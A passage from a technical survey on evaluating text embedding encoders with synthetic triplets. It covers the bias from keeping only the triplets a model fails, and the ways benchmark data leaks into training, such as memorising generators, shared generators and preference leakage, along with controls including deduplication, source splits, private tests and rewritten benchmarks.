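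Paraphrases need checking too. Li and colleagues report human checks of the distractors but not of the paraphrases, and one published paraphrase changes "at least 3,000" officials to "over 3,000". This triplet still works because its distractor reverses the whole claim, but it would not work if the distractor only changed the number slightly. Rizwan and colleagues left out some of CounterFact's ready-made prompts because they were not faithful paraphrases. For example, a prompt about the location of a Madrid university was paired with one about the best restaurants nearby.

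A test that repeats the same few edits can measure very little, even if every label is right. In CLSD, all four distractors for a sentence saying that the 2021 budget will not forget civil servants replace only the final verb. In Sentence Smith, negations and opposite words make up about two-thirds of the triplets, so the overall score mostly measures sensitivity to negation. The average of the failure rates given above is about 25% when each kind of edit is weighted by its share of the triplets, but 20% when all kinds are weighted equally. Reporting a separate score for each kind of edit avoids this problem.

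Counting triplets can also overstate the evidence. Rizwan and colleagues formed 25 triplets from each CounterFact sample, 125,000 in total. Triplets from the same sample share an anchor and often a paraphrase or distractor, so the full set provides much less information than 125,000 independent tests would.

### Selecting triplets that an encoder fails

A developer who finds a test too easy may run an encoder on it and keep only the triplets it gets wrong. This puts that encoder at a disadvantage in any later comparison. Suppose encoders A, B and C each pass 80 of 100 triplets and their errors are independent:

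| Triplets kept | Number | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Those that A fails | 20 | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Those that A or B fails | 36 | 44% | 44% | 80% |

In the last row, the developer drops the 64 triplets that both A and B pass. A and B each pass 16 of the remaining 36, while C passes about 29. C scores nearly twice as high as the others, although all three are equally good. Real encoders share many errors, so C would lose some accuracy too and the gap would be smaller.

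The disadvantage doesn't depend on these particular numbers. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) proves that a model's own vote cannot raise its score on the items a panel keeps for being hard, as long as the same answers are used for voting and scoring. The model's vote affects whether an item is kept only when the rest of the panel is exactly at the threshold. In that case, an item the model fails stays and counts against it, while an item it passes is removed, so the model loses a point it would have earned.

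Li measured this penalty on language models rather than encoders. On a set of coding tasks, a model lost 4.07 percentage points by voting on a panel of eight, but only 0.39 on a panel of 96. When the votes came from answers to one prompt format and Li scored the same models' answers to another, the models still lost about a third as much. If models from one family made up half of an eight-model panel, that family's other models lost 0.66 points.

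Selecting examples with a single model can do more damage. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four language-understanding datasets with each of 18 models in turn. Almost every model ranked lower on tests filtered with a version of itself, usually by several places, and none ranked higher. With the strongest filter, no model scored above 45% on one three-way classification task, where guessing scores 33%. The models' scores were so close that a few examples could change their order.

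Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters kept more examples whose labels human annotators had disagreed about. Filtering triplets by difficulty can similarly increase the share with wrong labels. Suppose 20 of 1,000 triplets have the wrong label, and an encoder judges the meaning correctly 90% of the time. It will fail about 18 of the 20 mislabelled triplets and 98 of the other 980. Keeping only its failures raises the share of wrong labels from 2% to about 16%.

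None of the three distractor tests above selects triplets because a tested encoder fails on them. Rizwan and colleagues chose CounterFact distractors by their word overlap with the anchor, which makes a test harder without singling out any encoder. Sentence Smith's filter might instead favour encoders that resemble the model it uses, since it keeps sentences which that model recognises as contradictions. When Li, Michail and colleagues replaced these sentences with ones the filter rated as probably neutral, most scores fell but the ranking of the 29 encoders stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The filter therefore doesn't seem to have determined the ranking.

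### Triplet scores and ranking in a collection

The 29 encoders' rankings on Sentence Smith and MTEB have a rank correlation of 0.54 (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). Li and colleagues see this as a reason to use both tests, because cde-small-v1, the best encoder on MTEB, came only 19th on Sentence Smith's triplets and might have a weakness that MTEB misses.

But much of this agreement comes from weak encoders that do badly on both. Among the ten encoders with the best MTEB ranks, the correlation calculated from the published ranks is about zero. Ten encoders are too few for a firm estimate, and correlations tend to shrink when the range is narrow. Still, developers usually choose among good encoders, and the triplets gave almost no information about how these ten rank on MTEB.

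MTEB also covers much more than retrieval, and neither Li and colleagues nor the other triplet studies report a correlation with retrieval alone. Rizwan and colleagues offer weaker evidence of a link. The middle layers that failed most triplets also tended to do badly on MTEB's retrieval tasks, and both results improved in later layers, but reranking scores stayed about the same at every depth.

Part of the disagreement arises because such distractors are rare in ordinary text. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) compares triplets of real opinions with 875 that GPT-4o wrote, in which the distractor repeats the anchor's vocabulary but takes the opposite stance. The encoder sentence-T5-XL scored 65.2% on the real triplets and 48.3% on the generated ones, while e5-large-v2 scored 60.4% and 26.7%. In the real opinions, shared words often signal shared views, so an encoder that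 relies on vocabulary does fairly well.

Which score matters more depends on the collection. In a debate archive, opposing sides often use the same terms, and an encoder that can't tell the sides apart will return the wrong arguments. In a recipe catalogue, the same weakness might never affect a result.

The fine-tuning results in *Your Prompt Should Do More* support both sides of this argument. Training raised the encoder's score by 46 points when paraphrased questions were present as distractors, but its ordinary SQuAD score changed by less than two points and did not improve. The ordinary score therefore didn't reveal that the encoder nearly always failed with distractors before training. But the distractor test would have misled a developer who used it to predict ordinary search results.

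One way to narrow the gap is to place the triplets in a realistic collection and measure where the paraphrase and the distractor rank among thousands of other texts. *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration* (2026) does this with triplets about reversed meanings, adding at least 50,000 clauses from the same field, such as law or medicine. The added texts need to be about as long as those in the triplets, because mixing single sentences with whole paragraphs made the results too noisy to use. Duplicates can also distort the scores. In an early experiment on legal text, 22% of the cases were duplicates, which raised the top-ten hit score by 16 points.

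## How leakage enters and how it is controlled

Leakage, or contamination, is any path by which information about a test reaches the model being tested. It can raise an encoder's score without making the encoder better at judging relevance. As in other kinds of machine learning, test items can end up in the training data, and developers can train on a benchmark's own training split. Synthetic triplets add three more paths: the generator may have memorised the benchmark, may write both the training and the test triplets, or may belong to the same model family as the encoder.

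### Test items in the training set

Some training sets contain so many queries that a few are bound to match test queries. Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues (*How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval*, 2022) compared the 250 queries of Robust04, the news collection in BEIR, with MS MARCO and with ORCAS, a click log of 10 million queries. They used an encoder to find similar queries and had people check the closest ones. The training data contained near-duplicates of 172 of the 250 test queries (69%). Thakur and colleagues counted Robust04 as outside their training mix, which included MS MARCO, but MS MARCO alone has likely matches for 53 of the Robust04 queries.

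Fröbe and colleagues measured the effect by training five ranking models with and without 500 leaked queries, varying the amount of other training data. As an upper bound, they also trained on queries and relevance labels from the test set. The table gives nDCG@10 on Robust04.

| Model | No leakage | Near-duplicate queries | Actual test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duet | 0.201 | 0.198 | 0.224 |
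| KNRM | 0.194 | 0.214 | 0.309 |
| PACRR | 0.382 | 0.364 | 0.391 |
| monoBERT | 0.394 | 0.373 | 0.396 |
| monoT5 | 0.461 | 0.457 | 0.478 |

Near-duplicates raised only KNRM's score, which was enough to move it ahead of Duet, and lowered the other four. One likely reason is that only the queries leaked. For example, the MS MARCO passage that answers a question about Lyme disease is a web text, while the Robust04 collection contains newspaper articles and government documents from 1989 to 1996. Fröbe and colleagues also found that the effect shrank as they added other training data. All five models re-order the results of a keyword search, so an encoder might respond differently.

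### Training on the benchmark's own training split

Many benchmark datasets come with training queries, and models are allowed to train on them. But the training and test queries share a collection, a style and often the same annotators, so the score partly reflects training on that dataset. In the SyNeg experiments, this training accounted for most of BGE-large's gain on SciFact. An encoder that scores several points lower without it might work just as well on a different scientific archive.

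Developers often combine generated negatives with public training sets, so if the final encoder does well on FiQA, the gain may come from FiQA's training queries rather than the generated negatives. A baseline trained with the same queries and positives but different negatives removes this ambiguity, because both models have then trained on the same queries.

### A generator that has seen the benchmark

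If the generator has memorised the benchmark, it can put test items into the training data even if the developer adds none. For example, when asked for a scientific claim and a paper that supports it, the generator may reproduce or paraphrase a claim from the SciFact test set.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) measures how much of a test some language models can reproduce from memory. The researchers gave four public base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep generating text after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and reference answer without having either in its input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced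 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

When the researchers marked the leaked items as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and the model dropped from first to last of the four tested. This adjustment is harsh because ERNIE might have solved some of those items anyway. The leak counts are probably too low, because the strict matching rule misses near copies. For example, ERNIE reproduced only 6% of HumanEval+, which reuses HumanEval's problems with different reference solutions.

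None of the 20 benchmarks tests retrieval or embeddings. BEIR has been public for years, so a generator could well have memorised parts of it, but finding out would require running the same continuation test on BEIR queries. Many encoders also start from base models, so an encoder could inherit memorised test data even without training on generated data. To benefit, though, it would need to have learned which document answers which query, and a model can reproduce queries without having learned that.

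Rephrasing test items before training on them does little to prevent leakage. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a language model to reword the items of three tests, then trained Llama 2 models on the reworded items. For example, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on the original school maths test and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Training on a Chinese translation of the MMLU questions and answer options still gave a score of 80.9%.

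These models trained almost entirely on the test, with 16 passes for MMLU, so the gains are far larger than a few leaked items would produce. Yang and colleagues also looked for accidental leaks and found rewordings of 12.8% of HumanEval, or about 21 of its 164 problems, in a training set written by GPT-3.5. Some of these may be coincidences, because simple programming exercises resemble each other. The effect on a test score is similar either way, since the model has trained on the same problem.

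Developers can also leak test data by putting test queries in the generator's prompt. In *Study on LLMs for Promptagator-Style Dense Retriever Training* (2025), language models generated up to 800,000 training queries per dataset from prompts that contained a few example queries. The examples came from a development set where one existed, but for SciFact and two other BEIR datasets they came from the test set. A few examples are unlikely to change a score much by themselves, but the generator imitates their form in every query it writes.

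### One generator for training and test

A generator that has never seen a benchmark can still leak information if it writes both the training and test data. In AVA, for example, Qwen3.5 wrote both sets of triplets from the same prompt, so an encoder that learns a pattern in Qwen's writing during training can use it on the test.

The problem gets worse when the two halves also share source material. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) describes a benchmark of 62,899 machine-written documents for library tasks, such as sorting texts by subject. The newer documents start from a brief that sets the subject, genre, audience and length, and several language models write their own version of each brief. In a pilot with 600 briefs and eight writers, splitting the documents individually left 598 briefs with versions on both sides of the split. With SHELF's 60/20/20 split into training, validation and test,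 the probability that all eight versions land in the same part is about 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, so chance alone would divide the versions of around 590 briefs, close to the number observed.

Research on chat models gives some idea of how strongly a generator's habits can affect a later evaluation. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when one language model writes the training data and a related one judges the result. In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained two smaller models separately on each set of answers, which gave three "students" per smaller model. They then had pairs of students compete on the same questions, judged by the models that had taught them.

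For two teachers A and B, let *w*<sub>AA</sub> be the share of comparisons that A's student wins when A is the judge, and *w*<sub>AB</sub> the share it wins when B is the judge. The excess for A is

$$\frac{w_{AA}-\bar w_A}{\bar w_A},\qquad \bar w_A=\frac{w_{AA}+w_{AB}}{2}$$

The preference leakage score averages this excess over A and B. If each judge picks its own student in 60% of comparisons and the other judge picks that same student in 40%, the score is 20%.

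| Relation between data generator and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator fine-tuned on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures come from the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. If the two students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means that each wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other teacher is. The effect is not universal, since the score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero.

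The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier identified the right student out of three 82% of the time, so the students had picked up recognisable habits. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

The size of this effect does not carry over to encoders. A triplet has a fixed label, so no judge's preferences affect the score, and leakage among chat models was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths. Encoders still share the underlying problem that the same habits shape both the training data and the measurement.

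### An encoder from the generator's family

Three Qwen3-Embedding models scored highest among the 24 untuned encoders on AVA, with triplet accuracies of 0.709 to 0.739. The next best encoder, MiniLM, scored 0.657. On the hard part of the test set, only the three Qwen models did better than guessing. A Qwen model wrote the triplets, so their phrasing may have resembled text the Qwen encoders were trained on.

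This result alone proves nothing about family overlap, because Babaei Giglou and colleagues had no triplets from another generator. Qwen3-Embedding might lead on those too, since it is a strong encoder in general and may represent the ontologies' subjects better or rely less on shared words. The three models also come from one developer and probably share much of their training, so their similar results are weaker evidence than similar results from three unrelated encoders would be.

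A second case, involving a Gemma encoder, is equally unclear. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) used Gemma 3 to paraphrase benchmark texts and measured how far five encoders' scores fell. EmbeddingGemma lost 0.15 points on average over the English tasks, while the other four lost between 3.0 and 3.7. But its original average was only 49.4, compared with 62.1 for the next weakest encoder, so it may have had less room to fall. On the multilingual tasks it lost 1.6 points, the most of any encoder tested. If EmbeddingGemma handled Gemma 3's wording more easily because the two models share a family, the advantage should probably have appeared there too.

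### Matching training texts against the test

The most common control is to search the training data for test items and delete any matches. An n-gram check looks for a shared run of words or characters. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. This check takes little compute and finds copies, but it misses reworded test items.

Checking for shared runs of words also works poorly on triplets, because their texts are short. AVA's sentences average 10 words. "An online gaming account is a subclass of an online account" has 11, so a check for 13 consecutive words could not flag it even if the training set contained an exact copy. Checking for shorter runs would catch the copy but would also flag unrelated items that share a template. In an MMLU example from Yang and colleagues, two different algebra questions match because both have the options "True, True", "False,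 False" and so on.

Embedding matching compares meanings instead, so it can find rewordings, but the developer has to choose a similarity threshold. Fröbe and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.91 for 90% of the flagged pairs to be real matches, and they could not tell how many real matches scored below that.

Hard negatives add a further difficulty, because the encoder that does the matching may have the same weakness that the triplets test. For example, an encoder might give the true paraphrase in the Sentence Smith triplet about getting somebody like Warren a similarity of 0.78, and the contradicting sentence 0.90. If both sentences appear in the training data and the threshold is 0.85, the filter would delete the contradiction and keep the paraphrase.

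Yang and colleagues use an encoder to retrieve the training texts most similar to each test item, then use GPT-4 to check whether any of them is a rewording. With ten candidates for each of SciFact's 300 test queries, this takes 3,000 short judgements, which is little work compared with generating hundreds of thousands of triplets. The method misses rewordings that the encoder ranks too low, and GPT-4 makes mistakes. It is especially useful for synthetic data because developers have the generated texts and can check them without knowing what the generator was trained on.

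No matching method can detect a shared generator, because two triplets about unrelated subjects can have the same flaw without sharing any content words.

### Splitting by source

Developers can prevent leakage through shared source material by keeping everything from one source on the same side of the split. The newer part of SHELF does this with briefs. The guarantee does not cover the older part, 42,532 of the 62,899 documents, because it has no stored briefs. AVA splits by ontology, which is stricter.

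Splitting the data by source makes memorised facts less useful, but it leaves patterns from the generator in both the training and test sets. An encoder trained on medical ontologies could still pass a test on engineering ontologies by favouring the candidate that shares fewer words with the anchor.

### Test texts newer than the encoder

All of SHELF's documents date from November 2025 or later, after the release of every encoder that Bommarito tested, so none of those encoders can have trained on them. Once later encoders have had a chance to train on the published set, anyone can generate a new set with the same labels and task design.

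Timing rules out direct copying of the test documents, but a new document may restate an old one that the generator has memorised. The writing style may also match the encoder's training data if that data included earlier output from the same language models. Bommarito also warns that source bias may affect SHELF's rankings by an unknown amount.

SHELF uses 25 models to reduce its dependence on any single model, but one still wrote 47.7% of the full collection. A balanced subset of 18,345 documents uses 15 models from 11 laboratories, and no model wrote more than 9.24% of it. As an outside check, Bommarito compared the results on subject tasks with those on passages from Project Gutenberg and on real library catalogue records. The encoders' rankings were similar, but their absolute scores differed. SHELF may therefore help a library choose between encoders, but it can't predict how accurate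 the chosen one will be on the library's own records.

### Private tests

Another option is to keep some of the test data private. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) describes a retrieval benchmark that combines open datasets with private ones, so that developers can't train on all of it. Comparing scores on the open and private datasets can also help detect leakage. Suppose encoder X scores 70 on the open datasets and 60 on the private ones, while Y scores 66 and 62. X loses six points more than Y. Leakage could explain that difference, but so could private datasets that cover subjects that suit Y. The private datasets may also be harder, but that would lower both scores and doesn't explain why X lost more.

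Keeping test data private has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the labels, and label errors are common in retrieval datasets. Developers who submit many versions of an encoder can also learn from the scores which version suits the private data, even without seeing it. And if a language model wrote or edited some of the private texts, secrecy doesn't remove any advantage an encoder gets from having trained on that model's writing.

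### MTEB's zero-shot score

MTEB's maintainers chose disclosure over secrecy. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe a zero-shot score based on the training data that developers report:

$$z=1-\frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

Here *n*<sub>total</sub> is the number of datasets in the benchmark, and *n*<sub>train</sub> is the number whose training data the encoder has used. The second English version of MTEB has 41 datasets, so an encoder trained on two of them scores 1 − 2/41, or about 95%.

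This is also the published score of the encoder that Wang and colleagues trained on GPT-4's triplets and public data. The score doesn't account for what GPT-4 had seen. If GPT-4 had memorised all 41 test sets and reworded parts of them in its triplets, *n*<sub>train</sub> would still be two and *z* would still be 0.951. No one outside OpenAI could correct the figure, because that would require GPT-4's training data. Chung and colleagues may still be right that the encoder's good results across the benchmark are a sign that it generalises well to unseen tasks.

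The score is coarse in other ways. An encoder trained on 100 examples from a dataset counts the same as one trained on all of them. Near-duplicates don't count at all, so an encoder trained on MS MARCO would get full credit for Robust04 despite the overlap that Fröbe and colleagues found. The score also relies on developers to report their training data honestly and completely.

At first, the maintainers' leaderboard showed by default only encoders with a score of 100% or with unknown training data. An encoder therefore disappeared from the list if its developer disclosed using one benchmark dataset, but stayed if its developer disclosed nothing. After complaints, the maintainers replaced the filter with a more detailed display. The score works best as a warning, because a low value shows that an encoder has trained on the benchmark, but a high one doesn't show that the test was new to it.

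### Rewriting the benchmark at test time

If an encoder has learned the wording of a benchmark, changing the wording should lower its score. PTEB tests this on existing MTEB datasets, using Gemma 3 to write new paraphrases for each run and averaging the results of six runs. The average score fell by 2.72 points for five encoders on English tasks, and by 1.21 points for a partly different set of four encoders on multilingual tasks. Frank and Afli suggest that encoders may be overfitted to MTEB and rely on particular words rather than meaning.

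The same researchers, Frank and Afli, then built a larger version. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) uses eight kinds of rewriting, grouped into changes of wording or style, changes of length, and translation. On 19 English datasets, the average score of 11 encoders fell by 8.4 points.

Most of this drop has little to do with memorised wording. Translation alone lowered scores by 16.1 points on average, and by up to 30.8 for encoders trained mainly on English, which are not expected to handle Arabic. Without translation, the average drop was 4.6 points. NV-Embed-v2 had the highest original score and fell to fourth place under HTEB. If only the wording and length groups are counted, equally weighted, it averages 68.1 and stays ahead of F2LLM-v2-4B (67.7) and Qwen3-Embedding-8B (67.4), so its fall in rank is weak evidence of overfitting.

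#### No larger drop with known overlap

HTEB also allows a more direct test of the overfitting explanation. Frank and Afli used MTEB's records to sort encoder-dataset pairs by whether the encoder had trained on the dataset. If overfitting to known training data caused the drop, the pairs with overlap should have lost more.

| Known training overlap | Pairs | Average drop on English datasets |
|---|---|---|
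| No | 157 | 8.84 |
| Yes | 33 | 8.35 |

Encoder-dataset pairs with known training overlap lost 0.49 points less on rewritten texts than pairs without it. This counts against the simplest overfitting explanation, that encoders do badly on rewritten texts because they trained on the benchmark's own training splits. Known overlap doesn't explain the gap between English and multilingual datasets either, since pairs without it lost 8.84 points on English datasets and only 2.10 on multilingual ones.

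The comparison doesn't rule out leakage in the encoders. The records list only what developers disclosed, so they miss undisclosed training data, as the zero-shot score does. The comparison also mixes different encoders and datasets. If the pairs with overlap came mostly from multilingual encoders, which lose much less from translation, this could hide a larger drop from overfitting. Comparing datasets within each encoder, without translation, would be a fairer test.

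Llama 2 models that trained on reworded or translated test questions did extremely well on the originals, so an encoder that trained on the originals may keep much of its advantage on reworded versions. In HTEB's retrieval tasks, only the queries are reworded. The documents stay the same, and the encoder may have trained on them too. The drop in score after rewording is therefore a useful measure of how much an encoder depends on wording, but a small drop does not prove that its training set was free of test data.

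Some of the drop may come from the rewriting, because even a perfect encoder would lose points if the original labels no longer fitted the paraphrased sentences. People rated the similarity of sentence pairs on a scale from 0 to 5, before and after Gemma paraphrased them. The ratings differed by 0.65 on average, partly because the meaning changed and partly, no doubt, because people rate inconsistently.

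The size of the drop also depends on which model rewrites the text. Frank and Afli repeated the English test on three encoders with Qwen3-8B as the rewriter, and the average drop was 6.8 points, compared with 7.9 for Gemma. For summaries, it was 1.3 points, compared with 6.4, perhaps because Qwen's summaries kept 63% of the original words and Gemma's only 37%. One of the encoders was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, but the published comparison averages all three, so it doesn't show whether an encoder does better on text rewritten by a model from its own family.

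Frank and Afli point out that encoders trained on machine-written text may perform better on machine-written rewrites, so they could look more robust than they are. This risk applies directly to generated negatives.

### Separating the generator's share of a gain

The controls above mostly deal with texts and dates. To measure how much of a gain depends on the generator, developers need to vary it on both sides. The simplest design uses two generators from different families, A and B. Each writes a training set and a test set from the same source material and prompt, with separate sources for training and test. The developer then tunes one copy of an encoder on A's triplets and another on B's, and tests both copies on both test sets. The following triplet accuracies are invented:

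| Training | Test written by A | Test written by B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 60% | 64% |
| A's triplets | 90% | 76% |
| B's triplets | 74% | 92% |

When training and test come from the same generator, the gains are 30 and 28 points, or 29 on average. When they come from different generators, the gains are 12 and 14, or 13 on average. The remaining 16 points depend on having the same generator on both sides. With *a*<sub>AB</sub> for the accuracy after training on A and testing on B, the calculation is:

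$$\frac{(a_{AA}-a_{BA})+(a_{BB}-a_{AB})}{2}=\frac{(90-74)+(92-76)}{2}=16$$

A study with only the top-left result would report a 30-point gain, more than half of which would disappear with a new generator.

All four tuned results are necessary. With only A's training set, the drop from a gain of 30 on A's test to 12 on B's could mean that B's test is harder to improve on. The gain of 28 on B's test after training on B's data rules this out. With only A's test, the score of 90 after training on A's data, against 74 after training on B's, could mean that A's training data are better, but they do worse than B's on B's test. The calculation cancels differences in both test difficulty and training data quality, as long as scores are not so close to 100% that they have no room to rise.

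Some of the 13 points that carry over could still come from habits that A and B share, since language models write alike in some ways. A third test set, written by people, would help measure this. If both tuned encoders gained only 5 points on it, the average gain of 29 would divide into 16 points tied to one generator, 8 that carry over only to other machine-written triplets and 5 that also help with human text. However, the gain could also be smaller because the human-written test is harder to improve on. Tuning an encoder on human-written triplets would show how much improvement is possible.

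Generators A and B should not be related. Preference leakage between chat models of the same series was still 8.9%, and a similar overlap here would raise the cross-generator scores and make the generator's share look too small. Sampling error is a lesser concern, since with 1,000 triplets in each test set it would be about 1.2 points on the estimate of 16, but measuring the variation between training runs would take several of them.

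The same table can test family overlap without any training. The rows would be untuned Qwen and Gemma encoders, and the columns would be triplets written by Qwen and by Gemma. If Qwen's encoder led by 28 points on Qwen's triplets and by 20 on Gemma's, most of its lead would reflect general ability. The average advantage of a matching family would be 4 points, half the difference between the two leads.

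Published work on encoders mostly varies the generator used for training or the one used for testing, but not both. Sinha compared four generators of training negatives and tested all of them on BEIR. *The Wisdom of Many Queries* (2026) trained encoders on queries from GPT-4o-mini, repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B, and also tested on standard benchmarks. These studies can show which generator's data work better on a fixed test, but not how much a gain depends on using the same generator for training and testing. The SugarCrepe experiments come closer, because Hsieh and colleagues tested CLIP on both rule-made negatives and negatives from ChatGPT. But they trained it only on rule-made negatives, so the smaller gain on ChatGPT's negatives could partly reflect differences between the tests.

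The full design would be convenient to run on AVA because its code and prompt are public. A second language model could write triplets for the same 50,548 groups of concepts, and the existing split by ontology would keep the training and test subjects separate. The new test set would also show whether Qwen3-Embedding keeps its lead when another model writes the triplets.
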